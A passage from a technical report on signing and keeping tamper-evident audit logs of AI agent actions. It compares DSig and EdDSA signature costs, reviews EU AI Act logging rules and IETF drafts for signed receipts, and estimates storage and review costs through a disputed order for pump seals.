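The proof assumes an honest signer. A dishonest one could fix the key and the nonce, since it chooses both, and then look for two messages with the same 128-bit digest, which takes about 2^64 attempts instead of 2^128. A firm that did this could send an order for 4,000 seals and later produce one for 400 that fits the same signature. At 100 nanoseconds a hash, the search would take a single processor core about 58,000 years, but someone with a large amount of specialised hardware could do it much faster. The supplier could still show its own copy, and an auditor who saw both orders would have good reason to blame the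 firm, since the supplier would have needed about 2^128 attempts to find a second message. A 256-bit digest would prevent this attack, but it would need almost twice as many chains, nearly doubling the signature's size.

### Delay and processor time

Aguilera and colleagues compared DSig with two EdDSA libraries, Sodium and Dalek. They used four servers, each with two eight-core Intel Xeon processors, connected by a 100-gigabit network. One process signed an 8-byte message and sent it to another, which checked the signature. They repeated this 10,000 times for each scheme. DSig had one core for its background work. The DSig figures below are for correct hints, since a wrong hint puts the EdDSA check back on the critical path. The table shows Dalek's results because it was the faster of the two EdDSA libraries.

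| | EdDSA (Dalek) | DSig |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sign (µs) | 18.9 | 0.7 |
| Time to send message and signature (µs) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Time to check (µs) | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Signatures made per core per second | 53,000 | 131,000 |
| Signatures checked per core per second | 28,000 | 193,000 |
| Signature size (bytes) | 64 | 1,584 |
| Background traffic per signature (bytes) | 0 | 33 |

DSig cuts the time an application waits for a signature by 96%, making signing 27 times faster in the first row. Signing is only 2.5 times faster in the fourth row, which covers all the processor's work, including in the background, so the computation falls by only about 60%. At 131,000 signatures a second, each one takes about 7.6 microseconds of processor time, nearly all of it spent making the key.

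The two figures are much closer for the verifier, because the background work takes it only 0.28 microseconds per key. Checking is 7 times faster by delay and 6.9 times faster by throughput. The verifier saves processor time because one EdDSA check covers 128 keys. Making and checking a signature takes about 13 microseconds of processor time in total, compared with about 55 for EdDSA.

The time it takes to make keys also limits DSig's top speed. With two cores on each side and messages at regular intervals, DSig kept its delay near 7.8 microseconds up to 137,000 signatures a second. Beyond that, the background core could not keep up, since each key takes 7.4 microseconds to make. Dalek reached 56,000 signatures a second and Sodium 34,000, and the verifier was the bottleneck for both. When messages came at random intervals, queues built up earlier and the delay rose more gradually. The store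 of 512 keys helps with short bursts, but once it is empty, the signer needs almost four milliseconds to refill it.

For messages of 8 KiB rather than 8 bytes, signing, sending and checking took 14.3 microseconds with DSig and 118.3 with Dalek. Part of that gap comes from the hash functions. Any signature scheme has to hash the whole message, and the EdDSA libraries use a slower function than BLAKE3, which DSig uses. An application could hash the message with BLAKE3 first and give EdDSA only the short result. Aguilera and colleagues do this in a later test to make the comparison fair, and DSig's remaining advantage there comes from its design.

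### Why fewer hashes did not win

With k = 16, a HORS verifier hashes only 16 revealed secrets, while a W-OTS+ verifier needs about 102 hashes. HORS therefore seems the better single-use scheme for this job, but its public key is 64 KiB. Aguilera and colleagues tried two ways to deal with the large key.

One option was to include the public key in the signature, except for the parts the verifier can compute from the revealed secrets. This is practical only for larger k, where the public key is smaller. At k = 64, the signature is 4,456 bytes, and signing, sending and checking took 9.6 microseconds, compared with 7.7 for W-OTS+.

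The other was to arrange the public key in a set of Merkle trees and include proofs only for the revealed secrets. The verifier receives the complete public key in advance and builds the trees in the background, so it can again check a proof by comparing stored values. This reduces the signature at k = 16 to 4,968 bytes, but each key now needs 64 KiB of background traffic per verifier instead of 33 bytes. It was also barely faster, at 8.9 microseconds for the best setting. The message determines which parts of the trees the processor has to read, so the processor cannot fetch them ahead of time, and waiting for memory uses up the time saved on hashing.

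When the team changed the program to load the keys it needed into the processor's fast memory just before signing and checking, HORS took 5.6 microseconds and beat W-OTS+. They still recommended W-OTS+, because every application would need the same change and the background traffic would remain. Their choice also depends on hashing with Haraka. With SHA-256, which is much slower on short inputs, W-OTS+ did worse than the best setting of every HORS variant. An organisation that must use SHA-256 for its records therefore could not expect to check signatures in 5.1 microseconds.

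### Checking before executing

The application closest to an agent log is a database that keeps evidence of who requested what. Aguilera and colleagues changed two databases, HERD and Redis, so that clients sign every read and write request. The server checks the signature, logs the signed request and then carries it out. They did the same for Liquibook, a program that matches buy and sell orders on a financial exchange. The hint is easy to give in all three because the client knows which server it is sending requests to.

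Every signed request in the log must be one that the server carried out for the client that signed it, and every request the server carried out must be in the log with the client's signature. The second condition is why the server must check the signature before it executes a request. Suppose the agent's side sent its write to the accounts with 1,584 random bytes in place of a signature. If the server made the change before checking, the accounts would be different and the server couldn't prove who had changed them. It might be able to undo a write, but it can't take back data that a client has already read. The check is therefore on the critical path, and its speed limits how fast the service can respond.

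The team measured response times by sending 10,000 requests to each service, one at a time. A fifth of the database requests wrote 32-byte values, and the rest were reads. Half of the exchange requests were orders to buy, and half were orders to sell. The table gives the typical time in microseconds.

| Service | No signatures | EdDSA (Dalek) | DSig |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERD | 2.5 | 57.6 | 9.9 |
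| Redis | 12 | 67.6 | 19.7 |
| Liquibook | 3.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 |

DSig adds less than 8 microseconds in each case, while EdDSA adds about 55. The relative slowdown from DSig depends on the service, with Redis taking about 60% longer than without signatures and HERD taking four times as long.

These figures also leave out the time it takes to save the log. The team lacked the persistent memory needed to write it to durable storage at this speed. They expect such a write to take less than 4 microseconds, based on another group's measurements, and the server could do it while it checks the signature. That is plausible, since the check takes longer than the write, but it remains an estimate. On an ordinary disk, the write could easily take longer than everything in the table. Each request also adds about 1.5 KiB to the log, which for HERD is many times the size of the data it stores.

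The design assumes that clients may try to escape the audit but that the server is honest. That may be reasonable for the firm's own accounts server, but the supplier's server is a party to the dispute. It could not forge a signed order from the firm, but it could carry out a signed request and omit the request from its log.

Two further tests replaced Dalek signatures with DSig in Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, which keep a group of machines in agreement even if some of them send false messages. The typical time for a broadcast fell from 123 to 33.5 microseconds, and the time to replicate an operation on several machines fell from 221 to 68.8. The replication protocol, uBFT, normally avoids signatures and takes 5 microseconds, but it needs them when a machine is slow or misbehaves. DSig makes that fallback about three times faster, though it is still far slower than the normal path.

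A malicious machine in such a group could try to slow the others down by sending signatures whose keys they have not pre-verified. The canVerifyFast function defends against this by letting the other machines handle the quick signatures first. Once enough of those have arrived to reach a decision, the machines ignore the rest.

### When the network is the limit

At 100 gigabits a second, the extra 1,520 bytes in a DSig signature add about a microsecond to each message. To simulate a network where other traffic uses 90% of the bandwidth, Aguilera and colleagues limited each connection to 10 gigabits a second. One signer then sent the same signatures to a growing number of verifiers, each with two cores.

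With five verifiers, DSig reached a total of 577,000 checks a second. It then stopped improving because its signatures and background keys, at about 7 gigabits a second, had filled the signer's connection. EdDSA was far behind at that point, but it kept gaining with every added verifier because its signatures use so little of the connection. With 11 verifiers it overtook DSig, reaching 603,000 checks a second with only about 0.3 gigabits a second of signature traffic. EdDSA needed 22 cores for checking to do this, so a designer would choose it for a system with a slow network and plenty of processors, and DSig in the opposite case.

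When many signers send to one verifier instead, the verifier's processor becomes the bottleneck. DSig needed only two signers to reach its maximum of 190,000 checks a second, while EdDSA reached 53,000.

DSig's advantage also depends on message size. In another test, a server with four cores received signed requests of between 32 bytes and 128 KiB over the same limited connection and spent either 1 or 15 microseconds processing each. DSig handled clearly more small requests than EdDSA. With 1 microsecond of processing per request, going from 512-byte to 2 KiB requests reduced DSig's throughput by 22% and EdDSA's by only 1.9%, though DSig stayed ahead. Above 8 KiB the two were about equal, and for the largest requests a server without any signatures did no better, because the requests alone filled the connection.

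### A later design without EdDSA

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, July 2026) describes a system that also distributes single-use keys in advance, though it does not build on DSig. The system is meant to protect the votes of blockchain nodes against quantum computers. The nodes form a fixed, publicly known group, so they can exchange Winternitz public keys ahead of time, ideally with each key reserved for one voting round and one type of message. They then sign their votes using only the matching private keys.

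Their version of the Winternitz scheme has no checksum. Instead, the signer varies a random value until the digest's digits add up to a fixed total. To keep that total, a forger who raises one digit has to lower another, which would mean running a hash backwards. Leaving out the checksum chains, the Merkle proof and the traditional signature saves space. With d = 16, a signature takes 1,168 bytes at a 192-bit security level, which is well above DSig's level. On an Apple M4 Max processor, signing took 6.7 microseconds and checking took 6.0. DSig was timed on different hardware and at a different security level, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but both designs check a signature in a few microseconds.

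Each message the nodes send must fit into a single network packet, which leaves 1,160 bytes for its content, 8 too few for that signature. For their main comparison, Kniep and colleagues therefore use d = 256, which shrinks the signature to 592 bytes but raises the signing time to 55.7 microseconds and the checking time to 44.3. The added time hardly matters for a blockchain whose nodes are spread around the world. In a simulation of about 750 nodes of the Solana network, the median node took 140 milliseconds to finalise a block, compared with 130 under the current type of signature, and the difference came entirely from the extra data.

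This design does not use EdDSA, so a quantum computer that broke elliptic curves would not break its signatures. But a signature no longer includes proof of whose key made it. The nodes can check each other's votes because they all hold the exchanged keys, but an auditor six months later would first need a copy of those keys and a reason to believe the copy was genuine. DSig uses 360 bytes of every signature for this proof, so the auditor needs only one long-lived public key.

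## What agent records do laws and draft standards require, and for how long?

To check an order six months later, an auditor needs the record of it and a signature that still verifies. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep such records for at least six months, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it does not require signatures.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system may have become risky or has changed substantially. It must also support monitoring by the provider, which puts the system on the market, and by the deployer, which uses it. These purposes don't include proving to a supplier what an agent ordered, though the same log might also be used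 for that.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out themselves which events are relevant.

*Article 19*, which activeMind.legal reproduces, covers retention by providers, and *Article 26* in the Commission's edition covers deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. If they begin when the system writes an entry, a deployer could have deleted the entry for the pump seals the day before the auditor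 arrived. A longer period may well be appropriate for a system that places orders, but the Act gives no figure above six months. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law's retention periods probably apply to the logs.

The requirement covers only logs under a company's control, which may leave a gap. If the cloud operator holds the only log of the purchase and is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, whether anybody has to keep that log may depend on the firm's contract with the operator.

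None of the three articles mentions signatures, hashes or any other way to show that nobody has altered a log, so a plain text file would meet their requirements.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and model versions does not satisfy Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was meant to do or check what, which such a log often doesn't record. The log of the purchase shows that the agent ordered from a supplier it had found an hour earlier, but not whether the employee expected it to ask first. An auditor would want to know that, but Article 12 specifies the log's purposes and hardly any of its contents, so a regulator could also accept a narrower log.

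The purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in the Act's Annex III. An agent that screened job applicants would be a likely candidate, but buying pump seals is not close to any of these fields.

Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them. Its preamble gives as one reason the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply. The amended *Article 113* delays the whole block of rules that contains the three articles. The new date for the uses in Annex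 III is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products regulated by the safety laws in Annex I, Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028, and notes a grace period for some existing systems.

### A minimum record that leaves out the quantity

Engineers drafting technical standards ask for more protection than the Act requires. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires audit records for agents to be tamper-evident. The draft, written by engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing standards for identifying software and giving it permissions. An IETF working group adopted it, and in September 2026 a new version replaced it under the name AIMS (AI Identity Management System). The new version still requires tamper evidence and, like the July version, has seven minimum fields. The table shows the July list, filled in for order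 d3.

| Required field | Possible content for d3 |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | The purchasing agent |
| User or system it acted for, if any | The employee |
| Resource or tool | The supplier's ordering service |
| Action requested and authorisation decision | Place an order: allowed |
| Time and an identifier for matching records | 10:10 and a transaction number |
| Security checks or risk level that influenced the decision | The agent's software passed its checks |
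| Later withdrawal of permission, and its cause | None |

The table has no place for the arguments, the details that determine what an action does, so the auditor cannot tell from this entry whether the number of seals was 400 or 4,000. Zhao points out the omission in the September version, giving an email's recipient as an example, and suggests adding arguments to the minimum. According to Zhao, item ASI02 in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a list of security risks from the nonprofit OWASP, already calls for logging such arguments.

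The mandatory records are also limited to permissions. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues require durable logs of authorisation decisions and of any later steps to restrict access. In the purchase, writing to the accounts would surely involve such a decision, but the closing message to the employee might not, and could then leave no audit record. Kasselman and colleagues also expect operators to be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards, so a careful operator would log more than the minimum.

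The draft lets operators choose how to make the records tamper-evident, for example by signing every entry or by keeping a hash chain whose latest link an outsider holds. It also leaves the retention period to each deployment's security policy, so an operator whose policy said one week would comply. A working group has adopted the text, but it is still a draft, and Zhao notes that its "MUST" creates no legal duty.

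### The two logging standards

Two formal standards deal with AI logs more directly. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards body. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers the duties in the AI Act. If the EU formally recognises the finished text of prEN 18229-1 as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it can presume its system meets the matching parts of the Act.

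VDE, a German engineering association, lists the topics in the European draft. They include how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what providers and deployers need for monitoring, and what to put in the instructions for use. Signatures are not on the list, although a standard could still call for them under one of those topics.

In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. In late September, Zhao found the first still at the final-draft stage and the second under approval. A catalogue entry from an earlier stage, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If there are no further delays, companies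 would have less than six months between publication and the date the first duties apply.

### Drafts for signed receipts

Several people have submitted individual drafts to the IETF that propose formats in which each agent action, or each decision to allow one, gets its own signed record. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no standing as a standard. It expires within six months unless its author renews it, and according to its opening page, it should be cited only as work in progress.

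Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, describes a format called Acta. A program placed between the agent and its tools checks each call against the operator's policy and signs a receipt for the decision. For the order at 10:10, a receipt might contain the following:

```
payload
    type             access decision
    tool_name        place_order
    decision         allow
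    policy_digest    hash of the firm's purchasing rules
    issued_at        10:10
    issuer_id        identifier of the signing key
signature
    alg              EdDSA
    kid              identifier of the signing key
    sig              128 hexadecimal characters
```

The 128 characters are a 64-byte Ed25519 signature written as text. Before signing, the program puts the payload's fields in a fixed order and removes the spaces, because a single extra space would change the bytes and make a genuine signature fail verification. Every verifier must support Ed25519, but Farley recommends ML-DSA-65 for new deployments. ML-DSA-65 is a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its signatures are far longer.

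Receipts can also form a hash chain, in which each link covers the previous receipt's payload and signature. If the firm later re-signed an old payload with a new key, the link would no longer match and the auditor would notice.

To match records from different organisations, Farley adds an optional hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. If the firm and the supplier both computed this hash for the disputed order, using exactly the same time, the auditor could pair their records immediately. A difference of a millisecond would change the hash. The hash does not include the quantity, so the records would match even though one was for 400 seals and the other for 4,000.

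Another of Farley's six receipt types does record the amount an agent may spend. A receipt for €4,800 would show the auditor what the firm's own software had approved, but would not prove what the supplier received. This type leaves out the organisation's name and the agent's identity to protect the buyer's privacy, so the auditor would need other records to connect it to the purchase.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) instead packages a whole session into one file that anyone can check with a standard Python installation. A lighter version for frequent monitoring takes about 200 bytes. The draft expired on 18 September 2026. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual IETF draft from May, has a separate transparency service keep the signed statements that agents' systems produce. It builds on SCITT, an existing IETF framework for signed statements about software supply chains.

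### Keeping the log without keeping the content

The dispute arose six months after the purchase, so the firm has good reason to keep its log for longer than that. But the log also contains the employee's name and messages, and other agents might read medical records or job applications. EU data protection law allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, for only as long as it needs them. Article 26 gives that law priority over the six-month minimum. Keeping every prompt and reply for ten years would be hard to justify, even if an auditor might find them useful.

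The technical drafts therefore include rules meant to keep sensitive content out of the record. Kasselman and colleagues advise servers to log an identifier or a hash of an access token instead of the token itself, which works rather like a temporary password. Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts. For larger data, a receipt can hold a SHA-256 hash and the size in bytes. Farley also permits a preview of the first 256 characters, which undermines the ban because an entire order for pump seals would probably fit in it.

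The hash is often enough to settle a dispute without the preview. The firm logs only the hash of its order and keeps the order in a separate store, which it can clear sooner than the log. If the supplier presents an order for 4,000 seals, the auditor can check it against the logged hash. Logging the hash also saves space when the content is longer than 32 bytes.

Hashing doesn't hide short or predictable content well, though. Someone who knows the wording of an order except the quantity can hash it with every number from 1 to 100,000 and compare each result with the recorded hash. At 100 nanoseconds a hash, that takes a hundredth of a second. An employee's name or a yes-or-no medical answer would be just as easy to find.

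An optional part of Farley's draft deals with this by adding a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field before hashing it. Someone who guesses the quantity can't check the guess without the salt. The program then builds a Merkle tree over the fields and signs a payload that contains the root. Suppose the receipt commits to four fields: the employee, the item, the quantity and the supplier. To prove the quantity, the firm reveals "400", that field's salt and an inclusion proof of two hashes, without revealing which employee made the request.

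Salts also let the firm delete content without breaking the log. If the firm destroys an employee's name and its salt, the remaining hash can't practically be used to recover the name, but the root and the signature still verify. Until it destroys them, the firm can link the hash to a person, so data protection law will probably treat the hash as personal data.

A log of hashes can only confirm content that somebody still has. An auditor cannot search it for other orders above €10,000, or read the data the agent received at 09:13 before it decided to buy. If the firm has destroyed the quantity and its salt, the auditor cannot recover the number, and can tell that a field called "quantity" existed only if some other record lists the fields. The firm might have deleted them under a sensible policy or to hide the number, and the log would look the same in both cases. If the supplier had received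 the salt with the order, it could prove the quantity from its own copy.

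## Is signing what makes an agent's log expensive?

Keeping a log that can serve as evidence takes several kinds of work. The agent's side signs each action, and the receiver checks the signature. Somebody has to store the signatures, along with the prompts, orders and replies they cover. Each entry has to be written to disk, or a crash could erase it. In a dispute, a person or another model also has to read the log. Papers on agent logs usually report signing time because it is easy to measure, but for most agents signing is one of the smallest parts of the work.

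Agents act slowly compared with how fast a computer can sign. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents averaged 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes per request, or about one call every 24 seconds. Even if every agent acted once every five seconds, one processor core making 53,000 EdDSA signatures a second could sign for 265,000 agents. Checking signatures is slower, so the receiver would need one core for every 140,000 agents.

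### What signing adds to an action

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) timed something very close to signing every action. Their Python program checks requests between agents of different organisations and logs each database read or write it allows. Each entry holds the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. The program links it to the previous entry and signs it with Ed25519. Adding an entry took 23.6 microseconds on average over 5,000 repetitions on a laptop.

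All the checks for a request with one tool call took 174 microseconds, or 191 in a rerun. Most of that time went on verifying who had sent the request. The total is about 0.02% of a one-second model call, and many calls take longer. The simulated organisations all ran in a single process, and Nguyen and Husain did not test the system under heavy load, so a real deployment would be slower. Even if the checks took 50 times as long, they would add less than 1% to a one-second call.

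Other signature schemes make little difference here. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) used ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme, on an ordinary eight-core machine. Signing took about 102 microseconds and checking about 89. In its design, the caller signs the request and the service signs the result, so the firm would also get the supplier's signature on what it received. Together, the two signatures and two checks take less than 0.4 milliseconds.

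Signing takes longer and produces more data when every component that handles an action has to sign. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) has each component sign a record of what it received and what it passed on, to stop any of them from changing an approved action, for example by replacing the payee's account number. In the Python prototype, the whole process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, including 4.21 for verification. That is over 100 times as long as making and checking one EdDSA signature, but less than 1% of a one-second model call. The proofs are also large, at 12.4 KiB for three steps and 49.4 KiB for 20, because the prototype stores a full copy of the signed data at every step. Zheng and Yang suggest storing only the changes.

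A median can hide the overhead of signing altogether. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Its recorder links events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, and then signs a transaction that would put the tree's root on a public blockchain. Plain text logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the recorder adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the typical event.

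But the typical event involves no signing, because the recorder signs only one transaction per 100 events. Preparing and signing that transaction took about 26 milliseconds, or 260 microseconds per event. At the speed Aguilera and colleagues measured, EdDSA could sign all 100 events individually in under 2 milliseconds, so most of the 26 milliseconds probably comes from the software that builds the transaction. The 48 microseconds also seem to be mostly Python overhead, since hashing a few hundred bytes takes about one microsecond.

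These timings come from invented workloads of 10,000 events. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from real coding tasks, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

The blockchain's fees could be a much larger expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated them by measuring how much work the transactions required on a test network. Recording the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For a billion events, the fees would be $23,000 on the secondary network and $69 million on the main one. Publishing a root for every 1,000 events instead of every 100 would cut the fees by 90%, but it would leave recent entries unprotected for longer.

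### Waiting for the disk

An entry that exists only in memory is lost if the machine crashes. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, timed writes to a hash-chained log. In a test program that kept everything in memory, a write took 39 to 56 microseconds. In a pilot product for financial institutions, which writes its log to a database, the median was 6.3 or 8.9 milliseconds, depending on the type of task. These medians are rough because they come from only 20 and 11 writes, but a write in the product clearly takes over 100 times as long as one in memory.

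The share of total time that Xi reports for logging and security checks also depends on the environment. Together they took at most 0.008% of a round of work in the test program, where a round usually lasted 5 to 29 seconds, and 0.079% or 0.110% in the product. The product's figures are a better guide for an operator, because a log that has to last six months cannot stay in memory.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs what agents do on a person's own computer. On a fast desktop machine with a solid-state drive, PunkGo took 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and about 1.3 milliseconds to record any other action. Zhang attributes most of this time to storage. PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, enough for 2,000 agents that each act every five seconds. One core signing with EdDSA could keep up with about 130 times as many agents.

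This is plenty for a personal agent, since Zhang puts the usual volume at hundreds to a few thousand actions a day. A busier service could write many entries to disk at once.

PunkGo also takes longer to produce an inclusion proof as the log grows, from 0.03 milliseconds with 10 entries to 19 milliseconds with 10,000. The proof for the larger log needs only 14 hashes, but the program loads every hash in the tree to find them. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries and found it impractical to test. The problem lies in the software rather than in Merkle trees, since a better program would load only the hashes it needs.

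An operator can avoid the wait by writing entries in the background, as Rajagopalan and Rao do. The agent then carries on before its entry is on disk, so a crash could erase the last few entries. If the purchasing agent's machine had crashed just after 10:10, the supplier might have had an order that the firm had no record of. A sensible compromise is to wait for the disk before any action that spends money or changes data, since even 9 milliseconds is short compared with a model call that took a second or more.

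### A billion signed actions

Suppose a firm's agents take a billion actions, and somebody signs each one and checks each signature once. The per-core rates from the tests by Aguilera and colleagues give these totals:

| | EdDSA | DSig |
|---|---|---|
| Signing (core-hours) | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Checking (core-hours) | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| All computing (core-hours) | 15.2 | 3.6 |
| Stored signatures (GB) | 64 | 1,584 |

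Nobody has run such a test, but the totals can be calculated by multiplication. DSig would save 11.6 core-hours, but it would add 1,520 GB of signatures and send 33 GB of keys to each verifier in advance.

Cloud prices vary by provider, region and contract. At assumed round prices of 5 cents for a core-hour and 2 cents for storing a gigabyte for a month, DSig saves 58 cents of computing once but adds about $30 of storage every month, which cancels the saving in about 14 hours. Over six months, making, checking and storing the signatures costs about $8 with EdDSA and about $190 with DSig.

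Different prices would not reverse this result for a log the firm keeps. If storage cost a twentieth as much, the saving would last about 12 days. At the original storage price, a core-hour would have to cost about $16 for DSig to break even over six months.

The firm could shrink the DSig signatures by storing the EdDSA signature shared by each batch of 128 only once. It could also leave out the Merkle proofs if it keeps the whole batch, because a verifier can rebuild the tree from the single-use signatures. If some keys were never used or their entries are missing, the firm has to store those keys' 32-byte digests.

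This reduces each signature from 1,584 bytes to about 1,297, and the total to 1.3 TB. The remaining bytes are mostly the 68 revealed values, which look random and so don't compress. Using longer chains as well, with d = 32, would reduce the total to about 577 GB, but that is still nine times as much as EdDSA needs, and the longer chains would require far more hashing.

All of these sums are tiny compared with the cost of running the agents. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the model use in their sessions would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or about 9.3 cents for each of the 432,510 tool calls. At that rate, a billion calls would cost about $93 million, and they would still cost about $93,000 if model prices fell by a factor of a thousand. A firm that preferred DSig for some other reason could easily afford the storage, but it probably wouldn't save money.

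### The content behind the signatures

Agents produce a lot of text, and a signature protects only text that somebody keeps. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on public software projects on GitHub. GitHub's own Copilot agent ran nearly all of these sessions. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls and take up 63.0 GB in Parquet, a file format that usually compresses its data. That is about 2.2 kB per call, including the prompts, the agent's reasoning and the results.

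The average session with a log had 45.6 tool calls, so its content takes up about 101 kB. Signing every call would add 2.9 kB with EdDSA or 72 kB with DSig. A billion calls would produce 2.2 TB of content, plus 64 GB of EdDSA signatures or 1.58 TB of DSig signatures. Content would therefore take up nearly all of a log signed with EdDSA, while DSig would make the log about 70% larger.

The number of calls per session varies a lot. Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 101 but a median of only 25, because a few sessions were extremely long, with one in a hundred having more than 1,400 calls. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million calls, or about 110 each. In *TraceDance* (2026), the average was 52.4 for Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Part of the variation comes from different definitions of a session. Richards and colleagues count each run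 of the agent as a session, while Zhu and colleagues count a whole conversation, which may contain many requests. Most of this evidence concerns programming, and an agent that buys pump seals may need far fewer steps.

An operator also has to decide which entries to sign. The GitHub logs contain 75.6 million entries, because prompts, pieces of reasoning and results have separate entries. Signing every entry with DSig would take 120 GB, almost twice as much as the content, while EdDSA signatures would take less than 5 GB. Signing only the actions saves space with either scheme, but each signed entry must then include a hash to protect the text that led to the action.

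Logging the model's full input at every step can take far more space than either kind of signature. At each step, a harness sends the model the history of the session, which had a median length of about 119,000 tokens in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 480 kB, as much as 300 DSig signatures, and almost all of it would already be in the log. The new text at each step averages about 1,800 tokens, or 7 kB before compression, so the harness should store only that and refer back to the rest.

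If the log contains only hashes, the size of the signature matters much more. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that carries out an agent's request issues an encrypted receipt containing hashes of the request and the result. The receipt is just under half a kilobyte, however large the request. A DSig signature alone would be more than three times that size. Making a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, including encryption, and checking one takes about 0.28 milliseconds.

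### Reading the log

Checking the signatures of a large log takes little computation. An auditor who arrives six months later has no pre-verified DSig keys, but needs to check only one EdDSA signature for every 128 entries, because those entries share it and the program caches each signature it has checked, using about 33 bytes. For a billion entries, the EdDSA checks would take less than five minutes on one core, and the hashing would take well over an hour. With the encrypted receipts of *Notarized Agents*, an owner can verify 100,000 actions in about 32 seconds.

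After that, somebody still has to work out whether the agent did anything wrong. Rajagopalan and Rao found that a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds to check a prompt for safety, roughly a thousand times as long as producing a signature. Checking a billion actions would take between 42,000 and 139,000 hours of model time, although many checks could run at once. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need almost eight minutes to review the average GitHub session. Signing the same session with EdDSA and verifying the signatures would take 2.5 milliseconds.

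A good log format can save much of that time. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an invented log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct. Searching a separate field for safety checks returned only the correct entry. They chose the questions themselves, and an investigator with a better search tool might have done well with plain text too. But even a modest reduction in false matches would save far more time than a faster signature could. The more detailed format added 204 bytes per event, about as much as three EdDSA signatures, which would be worthwhile for most operators.

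### When faster signatures are worth the space

The delay from a signature matters when the action is very short. Signing, sending and checking take about 55 microseconds with EdDSA and 8 microseconds with DSig. If an operator accepts a delay of 1%, EdDSA is fast enough for actions of at least 5.5 milliseconds, and DSig for actions of at least 0.8 milliseconds. An action that follows a model call takes far longer than either limit.

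A read from the HERD database takes 2.5 microseconds, far less than the delay either signature scheme adds. Either delay would barely slow an agent, but a database may serve a huge number of agents and ordinary programs. At a million signed reads a second, checking the signatures would take about 36 cores with EdDSA and about five with DSig. The signatures would take up 137 TB a day with DSig, compared with 5.5 TB with EdDSA. EdDSA would therefore still be cheaper for an operator that has to keep them all, and the operator would choose DSig only if the shorter response time was worth the extra cost.

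A financial exchange could well decide to pay for more storage to gain speed, even if it had to keep the orders for years. A trader whose order arrives 50 microseconds late may lose the trade to somebody else.

Protocols in which many machines vote are a better fit, because several machines check each signature and may not need it for long after they have reached a decision. For a billion signatures that n machines each check once, DSig saves about 3.1 + 8.5n core-hours. If only one machine stores them, the computing saved pays for the extra storage for this long:

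`months = (3.1 + 8.5n) × price of a core-hour / (1,520 × monthly price of a gigabyte)`

With the assumed prices, the formula gives less than four hours if nobody checks the signatures, 14 hours for one verifier, and a little over four days for ten. It leaves out network traffic, and including it would favour EdDSA on slow connections.

For agent logs, EdDSA is fast enough and cheaper if an action takes more than about 5 milliseconds and the operator keeps its signature for more than a few days. DSig is worth considering when actions are shorter and the delay matters, or when machines can discard the signatures within hours. In the purchase, the agent would probably have spent seconds deciding on the write d5, so the firm would gain nothing from DSig unless the accounts server was also handling a very large number of other signed requests.

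## What other ways of signing a log are there, and how do they compare?

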